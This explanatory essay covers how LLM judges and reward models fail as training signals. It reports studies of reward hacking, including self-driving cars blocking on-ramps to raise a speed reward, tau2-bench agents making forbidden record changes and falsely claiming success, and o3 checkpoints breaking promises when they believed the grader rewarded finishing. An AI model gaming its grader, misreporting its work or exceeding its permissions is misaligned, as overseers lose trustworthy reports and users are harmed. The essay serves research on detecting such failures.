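With 1,000 answers to choose from, the judge almost always picks a flawed one. Yet the flaw lowers the judge's rho over all answers only from 0.48 to about 0.44, a drop smaller than the sampling error with 100 labels.

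### Rare failures in a sample of 100

Often the validation sample won't contain the flaw. If 1% of outputs have it, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of them. Even when a sample of 100 contains none, the 95% upper confidence bound on the flaw's rate is about 3%. It takes about 300 random outputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one flawed output, and one example is weak evidence of how the judge usually scores the flaw. Getting ten examples would take about 1,000 labels.

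*Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of AI agents that carry out transactions, notes that agreement studies test whether a judge ranks outputs as people do, not what it misses. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, November 2026) shows how much a judge can miss. It uses tau2-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline and shop customers and can change their records. A written policy forbids some of the changes customers ask for. Im recorded 2,160 conversations, and two people labelled 120 of them. They confirmed 11 in which the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation the policy did not allow it to cancel.

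The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, was very consistent. When it scored the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it passed all 11 forbidden changes, or 10 of them when it saw full transcripts instead of shortened ones. With full transcripts, the results were:

| Evaluator | Fully correct conversations passed (of 55) | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54 | 10 |
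| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 55 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 52 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 15 | 0 |
| Rule-based check | 53 | 0 |

An agent learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong behaviour. GPT-4.1 mini passed 98% of the correct conversations and 91% of the forbidden changes, so training on its verdicts would do very little to discourage forbidden changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, separated the two better, passing 80% and 55%. With the policy added to its instructions, it failed every forbidden change, but also 40 of the 55 correct conversations.

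The rule-based check only compares whether the task called for a change with whether one happened. This requires knowing in advance which tasks call for a change. The check doesn't test whether the change was correct, so it missed 25 conversations in which the agent was supposed to change something but got the content or timing wrong.

If the judge passes 10 of only 11 cases, its long-run pass rate for such changes could be anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. Im also chose the 120 conversations partly by where the evaluators disagreed, so the counts don't estimate how often the judge errs overall. Still, the pattern is much the same in the full data, where the judge passed 92% of the 1,007 conversations that failed the benchmark's own scoring. That scoring mainly compares the final records with the correct ones.

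*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested how well five judge models could distinguish real successes on tau2-bench from conversations in which the agent falsely claimed success. With any set of instructions, no judge had more than a 0.65 chance of rating a random real success above a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5. The judges also rated agents that admitted failure as more likely to have failed than agents that falsely claimed success, so training on these scores would reward false claims over honest admissions.

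### How real quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study from OpenAI, measured what happens to real quality as language models are optimised against reward models, which are trained on human comparisons to supply rewards. Human labels at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead of people to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

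The small models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues described its path in terms of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-k selection it is log k − (k − 1)/k, or 1.84 for k = 16. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gains in gold score followed these curves:

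best-of-k: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If the errors were only random, a fixed share of the apparent gain would be real, and a term like α × d would describe the real gain. The β term is the loss from errors that optimisation exploits. For best-of-k, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. The researchers chose the best-of-k formula after seeing results for k up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with k up to 60,000.

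Gao and colleagues also proved that if quality and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the gold score can't fall while the reward model's score rises. They did observe such a fall, so these conditions didn't hold. Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

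The 2022 study found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one:

real gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence allowed in training, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain.

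Because of the logarithm, extra labels raise the useful amount of optimisation only slowly. If pM is 100, the limit stops rising once K reaches about 5.3. With 100 times as many comparisons, it stops rising at about 9.9, which is less than double. But the theorem assumes that everything known about quality comes from the comparisons. A language-model judge also uses what it learned in training, so a validation sample of 100 labels doesn't limit the gain in this way.

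### What a correlation guarantees under optimisation

Like validation studies, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a correlation. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting model, and calls the proxy hackable if fully optimising it leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. In one example, self-driving cars in a traffic simulator earn rewards for the average speed of all vehicles, which in ordinary traffic goes with shorter commutes. After training, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved quickly while the cars behind them stayed stuck.

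Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the real gain. With both gains in standard deviations under the starting model,

real gain ≥ (1/r) × (apparent gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The chi-squared divergence, χ², also measures how far the outputs have moved, but gives extra weight to outputs that have become much more common. For best-of-k selection it is k²/(2k − 1) − 1, or 7.26 for k = 16. With r = 0.48, the limit is (1.77 − 2.36) / 0.48, or −1.24. A judge that would produce a gain of 0.85 with random errors could therefore cause a loss if its errors are concentrated among the answers it scores highest.

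The limit is above zero only if r² is greater than 1 − (apparent gain)²/χ². For normally distributed judge scores, this gives:

| Answers per prompt | Real gain at r = 0.48 with random errors | Correlation needed to rule out a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.20 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 1.56 | 0.99 |

The required correlation rises quickly because heavier selection relies on fewer and more extreme answers, which contribute less to the correlation. The required values are for the population, so the correlation observed in a sample has to be higher. With 100 items, it would have to be about 0.83 to show that the true value exceeds 0.76.

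The theorem also suggests a remedy: subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. The penalty should be larger when the correlation is weaker, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes the method the same way. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model without a penalty, its true reward (again from a larger reward model) fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With a KL penalty it rose to 16.81, and with a χ² penalty to 16.94. They report each method at its best penalty strength, judged by the true reward. A developer would need human labels of the trained model's outputs to find that strength.

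### Why an accurate judge can be a poor teacher

A model learns little from a prompt if its likely answers all get nearly the same reward, even if the judge ranks them perfectly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training becomes very slow when the rewards for the model's own answers to the same prompt have low variance. A rank correlation can't reveal this problem, because squeezing scores closer together leaves their order unchanged. A judge with only three grades can also cause it by giving every answer to a prompt the same grade.

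The researchers trained a small language model with each of six reward models. One was the true reward, compressed so that its ranking stayed perfect but its variance was only 0.11. The other five correctly ordered 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers and had variances from 0.31 to 0.63. True reward rose faster with each of these five than with the perfectly accurate one. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy. With only six reward models, the confidence interval for the 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98, and accuracy looks useless largely because of the deliberately compressed model. The experiment shows that accuracy isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant.

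A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on whose outputs are in the validation sample. One of the reward models, trained only on other models' answers, ordered 76% of pairs correctly on answers of that kind but only 59% on answers from the model it was supposed to train. Razin and colleagues found that such reward models trained other models poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained model?

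Two benchmarks of reward models report high correlations with later results. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model. Users of Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models. The best predictor of a trained model's Arena score was its reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers that people had compared. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when each reward model's weakest categories, such as maths or coding, were given more weight.

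The correlation of 0.80 comes from only nine reward models, so its confidence interval is wide, from about 0.29 to 0.96. It is also the highest value from several ways of combining the categories, so it is probably somewhat too high. The figure in the paper's conclusion is 0.77.

The same study tested model-level rank correlations by having each reward model rank 20 chatbots and comparing its ranking with the human one. Rho and tau had almost no relation to how good the trained models were.

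In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models between benchmark score and performance in best-of-16 selection, which involves no training. They also used each of 17 reward models to train a model with a common reinforcement-learning method. The starting model averaged 54.1 on a set of tests. Weak reward models gave poorer results, but all those that scored between about 50 and 68 on the benchmark raised the average to around 60, and higher scores within that range brought no further improvement. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different model family than the one being trained, or had been trained on different prompts. The researchers call a good benchmark score "a prerequisite" for training but not sufficient.

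The figures 0.80 and 0.87 describe how benchmark scores relate to later results across many reward models. A validation sample measures how one judge's scores relate to human labels, so neither figure is a target for it. By Viola's worst-case analysis, neither would guarantee anything about the choice of a reward model.

### Models that follow the grader

A model can also learn to aim for the approval of its grader (whatever process scores its outputs) as an end in itself. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, this model acts exactly like one that does what its developers intend, so the judge's correlation with human labels will be the same for both.

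In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing a task.

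| Stage of training | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences also tended to grow during the run, though the trend varied from test to test. The researchers had implanted the beliefs, and these versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe released models. They do show that a model's reason for behaving well can change during training while the behaviour the grader sees stays the same.

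### The case for weak signals

Weak judges can still be useful for training because random errors partly cancel over thousands of examples. In Frick and colleagues' study, the reward model that produced the best trained model agreed with human voters on only 66.6% of the pairs in which the voters had a favourite. If scores and preferences are jointly normal, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.50 with a single vote, close to the 0.48 in the worked example. Training with it still raised the model's Arena score from 1178 to 1216, enough to win about 55% of votes against the original, and the 95% intervals for the two scores don't overlap. But training with four of the nine reward models did not improve the model.

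These gains came from limited optimisation. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from the original model, and each reward model picked the preferred answers from that fixed set, so the reward models never scored new kinds of answers that the model might have produced during training. The gold-score curves also show gains under limited optimisation, since they rise before they fall. Razin and colleagues found that, in the first few passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model could improve true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, because the imperfect model's rewards had a higher variance. With longer training, the improvement stopped sooner than with the true reward and could reverse.

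Keeping the model close to its starting point has a similar effect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so the benefit there came from limiting the distance.

Training can go further if people label outputs from the current model and developers retrain the judge on them, because the judge can then learn to recognise flaws that training has made common. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a proxy repaired in this way is no longer hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. This is the strongest argument for using a mediocre judge, but it holds only if people keep labelling throughout training.

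### Checks during training instead of a threshold

No single correlation can serve as a threshold for training. A correlation of 0.48 is enough to rule out a loss when a judge chooses the best of four answers, but choosing from 1,000 requires at least about 0.99. Reinforcement learning has no fixed number of answers to choose from, and it can keep changing the model for as long as it runs. The correlation also tends to fall as the outputs become more alike in quality, and the judge may make new kinds of errors on new kinds of outputs. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines this last problem, in which a judge's error depends on the version of the agent it scores.

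A correlation measured before training is still useful for rejecting judges and for predicting how much human labels should rise. If the judge's errors are random, the average human label should rise by about r times as much as the judge's average score, with each measured in its standard deviations at the start of training. For example, if r = 0.48 and the judge's average has risen by 1.77, the human average should have risen by about 0.85. If people label 100 random outputs from the starting model and 100 from the current one, the margin of error for the change is about ±0.28. A measured rise of only 0.2 would be good evidence that training is exploiting the judge's errors. If the human average falls from one check to the next by more than the margin of error, it is time to stop training or retrain the judge.

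People should also label some of the outputs that the judge scores highest, because that is where an exploited flaw collects. In the earlier example, 1% of all answers had the flaw, but so did 15% of those that the judge chose from 16. Twenty of the chosen answers have a 96% chance of including at least one flawed answer, whereas a random sample needs about 300 for a similar chance. (These extra labels are for finding flaws, and shouldn't go into the estimate of average quality.)

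Human labels can't reveal a flaw that the labellers also miss. If an agent wrongly reports that it has cancelled an order, a person who reads only the conversation may believe it, just as the judge does. Checking the order itself would expose the false report. Developers can run such checks on every output, so these checks are also much better than a sample of 100 at finding rare failures.
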